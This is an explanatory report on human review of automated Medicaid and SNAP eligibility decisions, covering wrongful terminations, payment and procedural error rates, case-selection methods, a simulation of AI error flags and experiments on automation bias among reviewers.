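# Human review and feedback loops in automated benefits decisions: effects on wrongful terminations, appeals and call-centre load

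## How automated benefits decisions work and where people can intervene

In an automated eligibility decision, software decides or largely determines whether to grant, renew, change, deny or end a public benefit. Agencies use this software for food assistance, health coverage and unemployment pay. In the United States, states run two of the largest of these benefit programmes under federal rules. Medicaid provides health coverage to roughly 67 million people with low incomes or disabilities, and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly known as food stamps, helps households buy food. States commonly hire contractors to build and operate the software, and at least 25 have given such work to the consulting firm Deloitte, according to KFF Health News.

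A computer can compare a household's income with payroll records in seconds, and a renewal completed this way requires no paperwork from the family. The same system can also wrongfully terminate a benefit, either by ending it for someone who still qualifies or by ending it without a step the law requires, such as proper notice. Most proposals for preventing this put people back into the process to check decisions before they take effect or to trace faults afterwards. A common claim is that such oversight reduces wrongful terminations, and therefore appeals and calls to the agency.

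### One renewal from start to finish

Each year, some weeks before a Medicaid enrollee's coverage runs out, the state's system collects data from other sources, such as wages reported by their employer or the income on file for their family's SNAP case. If these records show that the enrollee still qualifies, the agency renews their coverage and notifies them. The enrollee doesn't have to do anything. This is called an ex parte renewal. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2025) surveyed state officials about their practice as of January 2025. Officials in 29 states reported that the system processes more than half of ex parte renewals automatically. When the system can't process a renewal automatically, a worker looks up the data by hand.

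The software then applies the eligibility rules. It counts the household members, adds up their countable income, subtracts any allowed deductions and compares the result with a limit. Medicaid has many eligibility categories, each with its own limit, so the software must also place her in the right one. If it doesn't, the decision can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

Now suppose her wage record includes two months of overtime, which pushes her projected income above the limit. Before closing her case, the agency usually sends her a form or a request for pay slips, with a deadline (at least 30 days for most renewal forms). If she answers in time, a worker or the system recalculates her income. If the letter went to an old address, or nobody logged her reply, the system closes her case when the deadline passes. Many agencies also check income data between renewals. Brooks and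 colleagues saw a particular risk in these checks, because those that leave people little time to respond can raise the number who lose coverage over paperwork.

The agency must then send a notice that gives the reason, the date coverage stops and how to ask for a hearing. She can phone to ask what the notice means, appeal, or send the missing form late. Medicaid agencies must generally accept a late form for 90 days without a new application, and after that she can apply again. She may well do all of these, so one bad decision can appear in the agency's records as a call, an appeal and an application.

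After a pandemic-era pause on terminations ended in March 2023, states had to renew or end coverage for 94 million people. By October 2024, enrolment in Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program had fallen by a net 15 million, according to Brooks and colleagues. That figure includes both people who no longer qualified and people who missed a step, and it cannot be used by itself to work out how many terminations were wrongful.

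### Rules, risk scores and language models

The software in this example applies fixed rules, so the same facts always produce the same answer, and a programmer can in principle trace that answer to a line of code. Most of the termination decisions discussed here come from systems of this kind, with data matches as their input.

A statistical risk score estimates how likely a new case is to contain an error, based on past cases that auditors have checked. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used one that calculates a probability for each case from household size, income, deductions, shelter costs and a few other facts. Staff can then review the riskiest cases first. The score doesn't show where in the file an error might be, and a high-risk case may not contain one.

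Chohlas-Wood describes a system in which a language model, the technology behind chatbots, would compare a pay slip with the wage the caseworker typed in and flag any mismatch for a person to check. It would miss a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would point to it. His results come from a simulation, not from a system in use.

Adoption is uneven. Brooks and colleagues found only a small number of states using AI to help review Medicaid applications and renewals. For SNAP, APHSA, the association of state and local human services agencies, surveyed 39 states with the Urban Institute in May and June 2026. It found that 41% were already using tools that flag high-risk cases, and 82% were using or considering "AI or automation", a category broad enough to include ordinary software. The flagging tools direct a reviewer's attention but do not close cases themselves.

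### Kinds of error

A system fault is an error in rules, data or code that repeats in every case it touches. For example, if a programmer leaves a deduction out of the code, the error affects every family entitled to that deduction until someone fixes it. An appeal may correct a system fault only for the person who brought it, whereas it can fully correct a caseworker's typing error, such as entering $3,100 instead of the $1,300 on a pay slip, because that mistake affects only one family.

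It is often hard to tell from a single case which of the two has occurred. Marie Noon, a Michigan woman with a rare form of arthritis, applied for Medicaid in August 2025 and was denied in September. Medicaid is supposed to count only half the earnings of some disabled people. According to documents reviewed by KFF Health News and the attorney who helped her overturn the denial, the state's system had not registered Noon as disabled and so had treated her income as too high. KFF Health News reported that the system had misdirected other disabled people too. Deloitte, which operates the system, denied finding anomalies that cause routine denials of this kind, and the state said it knew of no systemic problem. To settle that disagreement, somebody would have to search other people's files for the same mistake.

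An agency may deny or end a benefit because it finds the person ineligible, for example because they earn too much. It may also do so because the person missed an interview or did not return a form. This is a procedural denial, which the agency makes without determining whether the person is eligible. Some people who receive procedural denials ignored the agency's letter because they had moved away or found better-paid work. Others still qualify, and for them the loss of a benefit is a wrongful termination even if the agency observed every deadline.

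### Two error rates for SNAP

SNAP has better national error statistics than most benefit programmes, but the figure that dominates public debate does not measure wrongful terminations at all. This is the payment error rate (PER):

PER = (dollars overpaid + dollars underpaid) ÷ total benefits issued

The payment error rate (PER) adds overpayments and underpayments together. If a state issues $1 million in benefits, overpays some households by a total of $80,000 and underpays others by $20,000, its PER is 10%. To estimate the rate, state auditors draw a random sample of recipient households each month, re-examine their files and interview them again. Chohlas-Wood explains that the auditors disregard differences up to a threshold, which was $56 in fiscal 2024.

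In June, the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, announced that the national rate of improper payments for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026). Most of this was probably overpayment, since the previous year's rate was made up of 9.26% overpaid and 1.67% underpaid (FOX 5 Atlanta, *SNAP*). The rate is based on a sample of households that receive benefits, so it excludes families whose cases the state has wrongly closed.

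A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers cases in which the state denied, terminated or suspended benefits. It is the share of these cases in which reviewers find at least one error in the decision, procedure, notice or timing. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* shows that the national rate rose from 23% in fiscal 2016 to 44.5% in fiscal 2023. The latest final figure is 43.81% for fiscal 2024, according to the federal table that North Carolina's health department posted as NCDHHS's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. Pennsylvania's rate that year was 28.57%, and Georgia's was 82.30%. A preliminary table, NCDHHS's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary*, appears to put the fiscal 2025 rate near 40%, based on data that end in August 2025.

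These figures include procedural errors, so they don't measure the share of people whom states wrongly refused or cut off. A notice that leaves out required wording counts as an error even if the household was plainly ineligible. In fiscal 2023, 44.5% of cases had an error of some kind, and the decision itself was inaccurate in 17%. The 17% figure is the closest to a national estimate of wrong outcomes, but it combines rejected applications with terminated benefits. It also covers only whether the state acted correctly on the ground it gave, so a household that missed an interview after proper notice would ordinarily count as correctly denied, whether or not it qualified.

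New Mexico's rate was 53.56% in fiscal 2024, far above the 1% goal the state set for the following year in its Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report*.

### Why the pressure has grown

Congress has now tied states' share of SNAP benefit costs to the PER, but not to the other rate. Until now the federal government has paid the full cost of benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 (H.R. 1), a state with a PER of 6% or more must pay part of that cost from October 2027. Its share starts at 5% of benefits, rising to 10% at a PER of 8% and 15% at a PER of 10% or more. A state that issues $2 billion a year in benefits would owe $200 million at a PER of 9.9% and $300 million at 10%. Only nine states had a PER below 6% in fiscal 2025 (Iowa Public Radio, *Farm Bill proposal fails in U.S. Senate ag committee*, 2026).

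For the first year of cost sharing, a state may choose between its fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026 payment error rates, according to Grocery Dive, a trade publication. Both years are over, so states can no longer reduce their first bill by making fewer errors. After that, each year's bill depends on the error rate from three years earlier, so payments made now will affect the bills that begin in October 2029. APHSA (2026) cautions that the fiscal 2025 rates mostly reflect how states worked before H.R. 1. The Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* reports that 38 states and the District of Columbia have lower preliminary rates for fiscal 2026. Cato, a libertarian think tank, argues from this that Congress should keep the deadline.

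The October 2027 date was still in force in early December 2026, though senators were bargaining over it. States with a PER of 13.34% or more can already postpone cost sharing by up to two years. Both sides have criticised this exception, which rewards the worst-performing states. Democrats want a two-year delay for every state. A farm bill with a one-year delay failed in the Senate Agriculture Committee by a single vote in August. A version cleared the committee along party lines on 16 September. Moynihan (2026), in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, reports that the chairman, John Boozman, calls one year his final offer. The bill needs 60 votes on the Senate floor and had not passed by 4 December, when Wyant (2026) wrote about the race to finish it in *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0*.

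This creates a lopsided incentive, because a state can lower its PER either by calculating benefits more accurately or by demanding more proof from households whose income is hard to verify. If some of those households give up, the PER falls and the eligible people who left are no longer in the sample. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, argues that this is already happening and points to Arizona, where the SNAP caseload halved between January 2025 and February 2026. Arizona's PER also fell, from 10.80% to a preliminary 6.48%, according to Cato. Neither the caseload nor the PER shows how many of those who left were still eligible, and some may have lost eligibility because H.R. 1 tightened SNAP's rules during the same months.

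H.R. 1 requires many adults without disabilities on Medicaid, chiefly those covered under the Affordable Care Act's expansion, to show 80 hours a month of work, study or similar activity, or to qualify for an exemption. States must apply this rule by 1 January 2027 unless the federal government grants them more time. From that date, they must also renew these adults' coverage every six months instead of every year, so the sequence of data match, form, deadline and notice will run at least twice as often for each person and include an extra test. People with disabilities are exempt from many of the new restrictions, but the exemption helps only if the system has recorded the disability, which is the step that went wrong for Noon.

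### Four points of intervention

People can intervene in this sequence at four points. The earliest is before the decision, while the facts are being entered. A caseworker who sees the overtime in the wage record can call the mother about it before the system calculates anything. In APHSA's survey, 74% of states had revised their interview protocols and added probing questions, which suggests that states put much of their effort into this stage. This work is slow, and caseworkers must do it without knowing which cases would otherwise have gone wrong.

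A person can also check a decision after the software or caseworker has reached it but before it takes effect. SNAP agencies call this pre-decision review "preauthorization review". An experienced staff member looks over the case, sometimes for only a few minutes, and returns it to the original caseworker if something is wrong. According to Cato, Indiana has funded 65 positions for a central team of this kind. SNAP agencies built the practice to catch wrong payments, so reviewers check cases that the state is about to pay. An agency could also send them closures, but the cost-sharing rules give it no reason to, because a wrongful closure adds nothing to the PER. When an agency cannot check every case, reviewers can find errors only in the cases it selects.

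On appeal, a hearing officer looks at the case afresh, usually with the claimant present and sometimes with evidence the agency never had. This can be the most thorough check a decision receives, but only claimants who appeal get it.

The right to such a hearing before a benefit stops goes back to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case brought by welfare recipients in New York City. The US Supreme Court held that constitutional due process requires the state to hold a hearing before ending welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting for one. The recipient must get timely notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to confront adverse witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), however, the Court let the government stop Social Security disability payments before a full hearing. Federal Medicaid and SNAP rules apply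 the *Goldberg* principle by letting a person who appeals in time, generally before the termination takes effect, keep the benefit until the hearing officer decides, though the agency may reclaim the money if the appeal fails. In SNAP, the benefit continues only until the household's current approval period runs out, so people who lose benefits at recertification have much less protection than people cut off partway through a period.

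The last point where people can intervene is in monitoring the whole system. Staff look for patterns across thousands of cases, such as a jump in procedural denials after a software update, a series of successful appeals on the same ground, or a surge of calls about one notice. Monitoring comes too late for the first people a fault affects, but it is the most likely way to discover a system fault, because a reviewer who sees one odd case at a time may attribute each one to chance.

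### The claim as a chain

The claim that oversight reduces wrongful terminations, appeals and calls combines several claims, each of which depends on the one before: reviewers catch errors, so the agency wrongly cuts off fewer people, so fewer people appeal or call. Suppose an agency closes 10,000 cases and 17% of the closures are wrong, which is the figure from SNAP. That makes 1,700 wrongful terminations. The other assumptions in this example are invented. If reviewers see 40% of the wrong closures, or 680, and find and correct half of those (the catch rate), they spare 340 people a wrongful termination. The other 1,360 still suffer one. If one in ten wrongly terminated people would have appealed, the agency receives 34 fewer appeals.

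Human review can fail to reduce wrongful terminations, appeals or calls for several reasons. Reviewers may approve the system's output without checking it carefully enough, a tendency known as automation bias. They may also catch many errors but prevent few wrongful terminations, if the errors they catch are overpayments. Correcting an overpayment reduces or ends a person's benefit, and some of those affected will call the agency or appeal, so calls and appeals may well increase.

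The number of wrongful terminations is only loosely related to the number of appeals and calls. Many people who lose a benefit wrongly may never contest it, so a large drop in wrongful terminations could leave the appeal count almost unchanged. People also call for other reasons, such as an unclear notice or a late decision. Review takes time, and households waiting for a late payment have reason to call. In APHSA's survey, 40% of states said they had reduced their focus on paying benefits on time to concentrate on payment accuracy.

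## Choosing which decisions people check before they take effect

The worked example above assumed that reviewers would see 40% of the wrong closures. That share depends on how the agency selects cases for pre-decision review, and it limits how many wrong closures reviewers can correct. The selection method also determines whether a reviewer gets, for example, a whole file with no indication of where to look or a single pay slip beside the wage that a caseworker typed in.

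### Six ways to select cases

An agency could check every decision, giving the reviewer the complete file. She could then catch any error that leaves a trace in the file, but not, for example, a job the applicant never mentioned. Even at 7.5 minutes a case, which is enough to check only a few parts of a file, an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a month would need 12,500 hours of review a month, or roughly 80 full-time staff. In *Is This Working?*, Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues advise states against thoroughly reviewing every case, even where they could afford to, because the extra step would delay everyone's benefits.

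A narrower policy is to check every adverse decision, meaning every denial, reduction or termination. The reviewer sees the proposed closure and the reason for it, and can check whether the household still qualifies. This is the only method on this list directly aimed at wrongful terminations. It misses wrong approvals and renewals at too low an amount. It can also miss wrongful procedural denials if the reviewer only confirms that the deadline has passed. To catch those, she would have to look for a form that nobody logged, a letter that came back undelivered, or wage data showing that the person still qualifies. If SNAP's 17% figure held for the cases she saw, about one in six would contain a wrong outcome.

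Random sampling gives reviewers a cross-section of cases, but when an agency samples 2% of its decisions, about 98% of the wrong ones take effect unchecked. A small sample can also miss a system fault altogether. If a fault affects one case in 500, a sample of 200 has only about a one-in-three chance of including an example. Random samples are still useful because agencies can use them to estimate how many errors their other methods miss.

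Fixed flags select every case with certain features, such as a large household with earnings. The reviewer receives a whole file and knows only that it resembles past cases with errors. Thorn, Baier and colleagues (2025) surveyed SNAP agencies for a study commissioned by USDA, *Understanding Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy*, and found that 15 of the 44 that responded used a tool to pick out risky cases. Eight described theirs as written instructions or a checklist.

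They then tested three states' flags on cases that auditors had already examined, using data from the year before each tool launched. Kansas flagged households of three or four people that received a benefit of at least $400 and had more than $400 in earnings, child support or both. Missouri flagged cases with earnings above $200 and a benefit of at least $200. Rhode Island flagged cases with any one of six features, including a benefit above $200 and any income from self-employment. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Thorn and colleagues published.

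| State | Share of all cases flagged | Share of cases with errors that were flagged | Error rate among flagged cases | Error rate among unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 6% | 16% | 23% | 8% |
| Missouri | 18% | 32% | 68% | 32% |
| Rhode Island | 90% | 86% | 46% | 67% |

Cases flagged in Kansas and Missouri were more likely than others to contain errors, but the flags missed most of the cases with errors. Rhode Island's tool flags most of the cases with errors, so Thorn and colleagues consider it more likely to improve the PER. But flagging 90% of cases at random would have caught about 90% of those with errors, slightly more than the tool did. In this sample, unflagged cases were more likely than flagged ones to contain an error. The test counted errors of any size, so the tool may be better at finding large ones. The researchers also couldn't reproduce one of the tool's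 six criteria from the public data. Rhode Island doesn't have the staff to review every case the tool flags.

A risk score sorts the reviewer's queue from the most to the least risky case. In APHSA's survey, 21 of 38 states said they were using predictive analytics to identify high-risk cases. The models have little training data, since each state audits only about 1,000 SNAP cases a year, according to APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026). Better Government Lab's *QC Data Workshop* (2026) summarises a March meeting where state analysts compared methods. One state's model checks for mortgage payments and insurance premiums that end in round numbers, which may be guesses. Another state found that a caseworker's experience was among the best predictors of error, while a third found that it predicted nothing. Most participants preferred a short list of likely errors to a long list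 that would miss fewer. Risk scores tend to miss unusual errors and new ones that don't appear in the audit data.

An AI flag identifies a specific discrepancy, so the reviewer can go straight to it. In the design Chohlas-Wood describes, the language model would also compare the decision with the written policy given to caseworkers. This comparison could reveal a deduction missing from the code if the written policy is correct, but it would still miss undisclosed income. Participants in the March workshop said interviewers are sometimes reluctant to ask the questions that would reveal such facts.

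Virginia's existing tool for alerting workers to specific potential errors suggests how such flags could go wrong. Workers told Thorn and colleagues that it raised unnecessary alerts, and one described it cross-checking a case that a worker was closing because the client had died. Workers must explain why they dismiss an alert, but some type "N/A" or "X" to get to the next screen.

### Why fixed rules give no warning of doubt

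Many machine-learning systems handle the cases that a model classifies with high confidence and refer the rest to a person. For example, a model that reads pay slips might assign a probability of 99% to one reading and 60% to another. The agency could then send every reading below 90% to a caseworker. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that readings marked 90% are correct about nine times in ten.

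Fixed-rule eligibility software produces no such probability. If a household's countable income is $2,010 and the limit is $2,000, the result is "ineligible". The result would look the same if a programmer had left out a $300 deduction that made the household eligible. The output also doesn't show when a fact is missing, such as the disability that Michigan's system reportedly failed to register for Marie Noon.

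An agency can build substitutes for a confidence score. It could send a case to a reviewer when income falls within 5% of the limit or when two data sources disagree. These rules would catch some doubtful inputs, but they would miss a mistake in the code that puts a household's calculated income far over the limit while the data sources agree. Another substitute is a risk score, which estimates the probability of an error in each case. The estimate is based on errors auditors found in the past, so it is a poor guide to a fault introduced by a recent software update.

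### Software that may renew but not terminate

Agencies can avoid part of this problem by letting software approve or renew benefits but allowing only a person to end them. With this asymmetric design, the agency doesn't need to know which decisions are uncertain, because a person checks every proposed termination.

Medicaid's ex parte renewals follow this principle up to a point. The agency can renew coverage from data alone, but before ending it, the agency must contact the enrollee and consider whether she qualifies in another Medicaid category. An outdated wage record can therefore lead the agency to send an unnecessary form, but it won't end her coverage unless something else also goes wrong.

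That second failure is often that the person doesn't reply by the deadline, and the system may then close the case with no caseworker involved. To take invented numbers, suppose an agency has 10,000 renewals due and the data confirm 6,000 of them. Of the other 4,000 people, 2,500 return the form and 1,500 don't. In a fully asymmetric design, a person would check the 1,500 cases with no reply before closing any of them, as well as any case where the returned form pointed to a termination. At ten minutes each, the cases with no reply would take 250 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to check all 10,000 renewals.

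The main objection to checking only terminations is that mistakes in the enrollee's favour go through unchecked. Someone whose new job hasn't yet appeared in the wage data keeps her coverage until the next check. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the agency weighs undeserved coverage against leaving an eligible person unable to fill a prescription. In SNAP, the cost-sharing rules give states a reason to catch mistakes in the enrollee's favour. The design also does nothing for people who stay enrolled but receive too little. And it protects people only if the reviewer really examines each termination, which automation bias can prevent.

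### A simulation of risk scores and AI flags

Chohlas-Wood's simulation, published in November 2026, is the most detailed comparison of selection methods for SNAP. He used the public version of the federal quality-control data, in which auditors record the size, cause and location of each error they find. He trained a risk model on cases from fiscal 2022 and 2023, then simulated reviews of fiscal 2024 cases in the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia.

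In the risk-score version, reviewers start with the riskiest case and check one or more categories of information, such as earned income or shelter costs. Each category check takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of finding and correcting all the errors in that category. The simulation tries different numbers of categories and reports the best result for each level of spending. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that using the best result is optimistic, because a real agency would have to choose the categories in advance.

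For the AI version, he sorted the errors the auditors had found by cause. He assumed that a language model could detect errors such as typing mistakes, misapplied policy and wrong arithmetic, but not information the household had failed to report. Each detectable error had an 80% chance of producing a flag, and one flag in five was false. Checking a flag took 5 minutes, and reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors they checked. In the combined version, reviewers checked all the flags first, in order of risk, and then made ordinary category checks on cases without flags.

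Twenty-seven jurisdictions began with a simulated PER at or above the 6% cost-sharing threshold. Combined review brought 26 of them below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. The exception was the District of Columbia, which needed to eliminate about 57% of its error dollars, but combined review eliminated 55%. In the 25 jurisdictions where risk scores alone and combined review both succeeded, risk scores alone cost a median of about seven times as much. AI flags alone were enough in California, where risk scores needed about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, AI flags alone could not bring the PER below 6% at any level of spending.

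Chohlas-Wood created the AI's flags by taking the errors auditors had recorded, randomly removing some and adding false ones. No language model read a case file, so the AI's ability to detect errors is an assumption rather than a finding.

Much of the sevenfold difference comes from the assumed times and success rates. Checking 100 flags takes reviewers 500 minutes and corrects 64 errors, or about one every 8 minutes. An ordinary check of a category with errors succeeds half the time, so each success takes 20 minutes on average, not counting checks of categories without errors. The difference fell from about sevenfold to 2.8-fold when Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary checks from 50% to 80%, and to 3.5-fold when he instead halved the time they took.

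Combined review remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under every alternative assumption he tried, but it did not always bring more of them below 6%. If reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors behind the flags, it brought 24 jurisdictions below 6%, one fewer than risk scores alone. This is because a flagged case is not searched further, so any error the reviewer fails to correct stays in the payment. The results for AI flags alone depended more on the assumptions. They succeeded in 14 jurisdictions if the AI could detect a narrower set of errors, and in all 27 if it could also detect facts missing from the file.

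The simulation treats each detection as independent. A real model might misread the same kind of pay slip every time, which would leave one group of households with far more uncorrected errors than the average. The public data also exclude households that auditors found to be wholly ineligible, and the starting error rates are usually a few percentage points below the official ones. The simulation therefore probably understates both how many states are in trouble and how hard it would be to get them out.

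### What states have tried

Arizona has a specialist team that reviews SNAP cases before the final decision, and staff must pass a policy test to join it. U.S. Digital Response's *Double check cases before final determination* calls the approach "extremely effective". The organisation, which gives governments free technical help, compared the team's records with audit data and found income and benefit criteria that "could be used to catch almost two-thirds of errors". This figure estimates what better case selection could achieve, and doesn't measure how many errors the team corrected or what the payment error rate would have been without the team.

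Arizona's overall error rate is not much help in judging the review team, because too much else changed at the same time. KJZZ's *Arizona's food stamp 'error rate' worsened, putting federal funding at risk* (2026) reported that the rate had worsened in USDA's fiscal 2025 figures. The preliminary improvement since then coincided with the steep fall in caseload described earlier. Arizona has also put $10.8 million of one-time money into 146 positions meant to reduce errors, according to Arizona Center for Economic Progress' *What to know about USDA's new SNAP payment error rate for Arizona*.

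Another state, which Chohlas-Wood does not name, projected that targeted reviews would reduce its PER by about 25%. His source is a case study by the Safety Net Response Network, which shares advice on reducing SNAP errors. The state planned to select cases with three simple rules. Experienced caseworkers took less than 5 minutes a case when they checked only earned and unearned income, and checking other parts of the file as well took about 7.5 minutes. A 25% reduction would lower a 10% PER to 7.5%, which is still high enough for cost sharing. The state based its projection on past errors and its own estimate of how many errors reviewers could correct. At the March workshop described by Better Government Lab, several participants said that a second reviewer almost always catches errors, but participants were also unsure whether a five-minute review can find and fix them.

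Wisconsin has measured the results of software that holds back the benefit in a flagged case until a second person has reviewed the file. Between April 2022 and December 2024 the tool flagged 18,109 cases, and staff corrected at least one error in 4,541 of them, or 25%. The count includes trivial errors, such as a typo in an address. The state estimates that the reviews prevented about $400,000 in overpayments and corrected about $300,000 in underpayments, a total of roughly $39 per case reviewed. Correcting the underpayments raised those households' benefits. Wisconsin's payment error rate had already been below 6% since fiscal 2019, so the electronic tool can't have brought it to that level. An earlier checklist might have contributed, but staff used it inconsistently.

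Thorn and colleagues could test the effect of a tool on the PER in only one state, Minnesota, which used one from January 2016 until the end of 2019. They compared its quarterly PERs with those of six agencies that had no tool. Using a statistical model, they estimated a fall of 1.4 percentage points, or about an eighth of Minnesota's average PER. They also ran a simpler test, which required eight consecutive quarters below the median to show a lasting improvement. Minnesota had three. They caution against treating the fall as a true effect because they had only one state and few quarters of data from before the launch, and because further checks pointed to bias.

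Some checks are much lighter than these. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service describes one state's checklist, called "2-4-Q" for "two minutes for quality", which reminds workers to complete every step before they certify a case. The agency presents it as good practice but doesn't report how many errors it prevents.

### Why a lower PER can coexist with more wrongful terminations

None of these results measure wrongful terminations, which the payment error rate (PER) excludes. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (Digital Government Hub, 2026) reports that improper denials and terminations carry no penalty, and that a proposed federal rule would have addressed this.

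The selection methods have the same gap. The Kansas and Missouri flags both require a minimum benefit, as did Wisconsin's original checklist. A household about to lose its whole benefit has a new benefit of zero, so its closure could never meet these criteria. Risk models trained on audits of active cases also miss wrongful closures, because the training data contain none. States could fill the gap by auditing more closures and training a separate model on them.

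The payment error rate (PER) can fall even as more eligible households wrongly lose benefits. Suppose 1,000 eligible households each receive $200 a month in food assistance, but 100 of them should receive only $50. The overpayments total $15,000 out of $200,000, so the PER is 7.5%. The state then asks households with irregular earnings for more pay slips. Fifty households miss the deadline and lose their benefits, including 20 that were overpaid. The remaining 950 households receive $190,000, of which $12,000 is overpaid. The PER falls to 6.3%, although the state has not corrected any payments.

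Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) report in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* that national SNAP participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million since H.R. 1 passed. They attribute the fall to states' efforts to limit their share of costs and to the law's other cuts. The total doesn't show how many people lost benefits through extra checks, or how many of those people still qualified.

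Many states are adding document requests like the one in the example. In APHSA's survey, 20 of 38 states had reduced or planned to reduce their reliance on self-attestation (accepting an applicant's statement without proof). Maria Reyes-Gaskin, who led U.S. Digital Response's work on payment errors, warns in its *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates* that tighter verification can create new errors and slow access for eligible families. False AI flags could add to the problem by prompting caseworkers to ask for documents that households don't need to provide. Chohlas-Wood raises this risk, but his simulation does not measure it.

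Review can also delay benefits. Under Wisconsin's original checklist, flagged cases sat in reviewers' email inboxes when staff were away or overloaded. The electronic version now alerts reviewers when a case has waited too long. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the head of the state's benefits agency said safeguards against errors had disrupted workflow and led to backlogs. FRAC notes that when an agency is slow to act on a reported change, the case becomes more likely to be both late and wrong.

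Zielinskie and colleagues recommend tracking procedural denials, processing times and the case and procedural error rate alongside the PER. To compare two selection methods inexpensively, they suggest using one for even-numbered cases and the other for odd-numbered cases, then counting the errors each finds. An agency could test reviews of terminations the same way. Staff would review every proposed closure with an even case number, and the rest would proceed as usual. The agency would then audit a random sample from each half, including people who never appealed or reapplied, to see how many had lost benefits while still eligible.

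## Whether a person who approves a machine's decision catches its errors

The earlier example of 10,000 closures assumed that reviewers catch 50% of errors. If they caught only 10% of the 680 wrong closures they reviewed, they would have spared 68 people a wrongful termination instead of 340. Published measurements of the catch rate are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from experiments and from scandals in which someone later rechecked old decisions.

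### What a reviewer needs

In the case of the mother whose overtime pushed her projected income above the Medicaid limit, if the reviewer's screen shows only that income, the limit and the word "ineligible", the reviewer can confirm only that the income is above the limit. To find the error, the reviewer needs time to open the record and see the underlying evidence, in this case the wages for each month, which would show that two months were unusual. The reviewer also needs to know how the programme treats irregular earnings, because the software may have applied the wrong rule, and needs the authority to change the result.

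The check can become a formality if the reviewer lacks any one of these. In Marie Noon's case, more time would not have helped a reviewer who didn't know Medicaid's rule on disabled people's earnings, or who had no information showing that Noon was disabled.

Formal authority to overrule a machine may not be enough either. In one Dutch city, caseworkers assess welfare claims with a rule engine called Avola, and according to the city's public register of algorithms, the caseworker has the final say. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) discussed the system with city staff, ombudsman staff and civil society groups. A legal adviser from one of those groups pointed out that the register can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. A caseworker may be short of time, and she may have to write a justification for quality staff to check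 if she departs from Avola's result, but not if she agrees with it.

This concern came from a workshop, and the researchers did not observe caseworkers at work. The city had no data that could confirm it or rule it out. In the city's own assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights, the written answer to a question about error metrics was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

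### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The second mistake matters for any agency that uses AI flags, since staff may assume an unflagged case has no problems. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased people's reliance on decision aids, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced it. Benefits work is complex and usually hurried. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject correct advice.

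Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prior beliefs. A reviewer who believes that self-employed people hide income might approve the wrongful closure of a self-employed cleaner's case, yet question the same result for a salaried clerk. Her overall rate of disagreement with the software could seem acceptable even if most of the errors she missed affected self-employed people.

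In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for both tendencies in three Dutch experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias.

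The second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, gave the same result. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment used civil servants, and neither tendency appeared. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more alert, which may be right but is an explanation after the fact.

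These results are less reassuring about review than they first appear. The test for automation bias compared an algorithm with a human expert, so a reviewer who deferred equally to software and colleagues would show no bias but could still miss most errors. The contradictory evidence also appeared next to the prediction, whereas a benefits reviewer often has to look for it.

Better evidence that officials can catch a machine's errors comes from a child-protection hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a tool that showed hotline staff a risk score for each report of possible abuse. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even though overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's allegations, which the tool did not use. A benefits reviewer who sees only the data the software used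 has no other information to check its decision against.

### Experiments with benefits staff

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles. They help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules, on topics where agency staff often make mistakes. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw suggestions from what looked like a live chatbot. The researchers had chosen every suggestion in advance to give each participant's chatbot one of ten accuracy levels between 53% and 100%.

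The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots averaged 57%, and those with the most accurate averaged 76%. The suggestions helped overall, but wrong ones reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points on the 35 questions for which some participants saw one. The control group answered 38% of those questions correctly. On the easy questions in this set, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 75% to about 30%.

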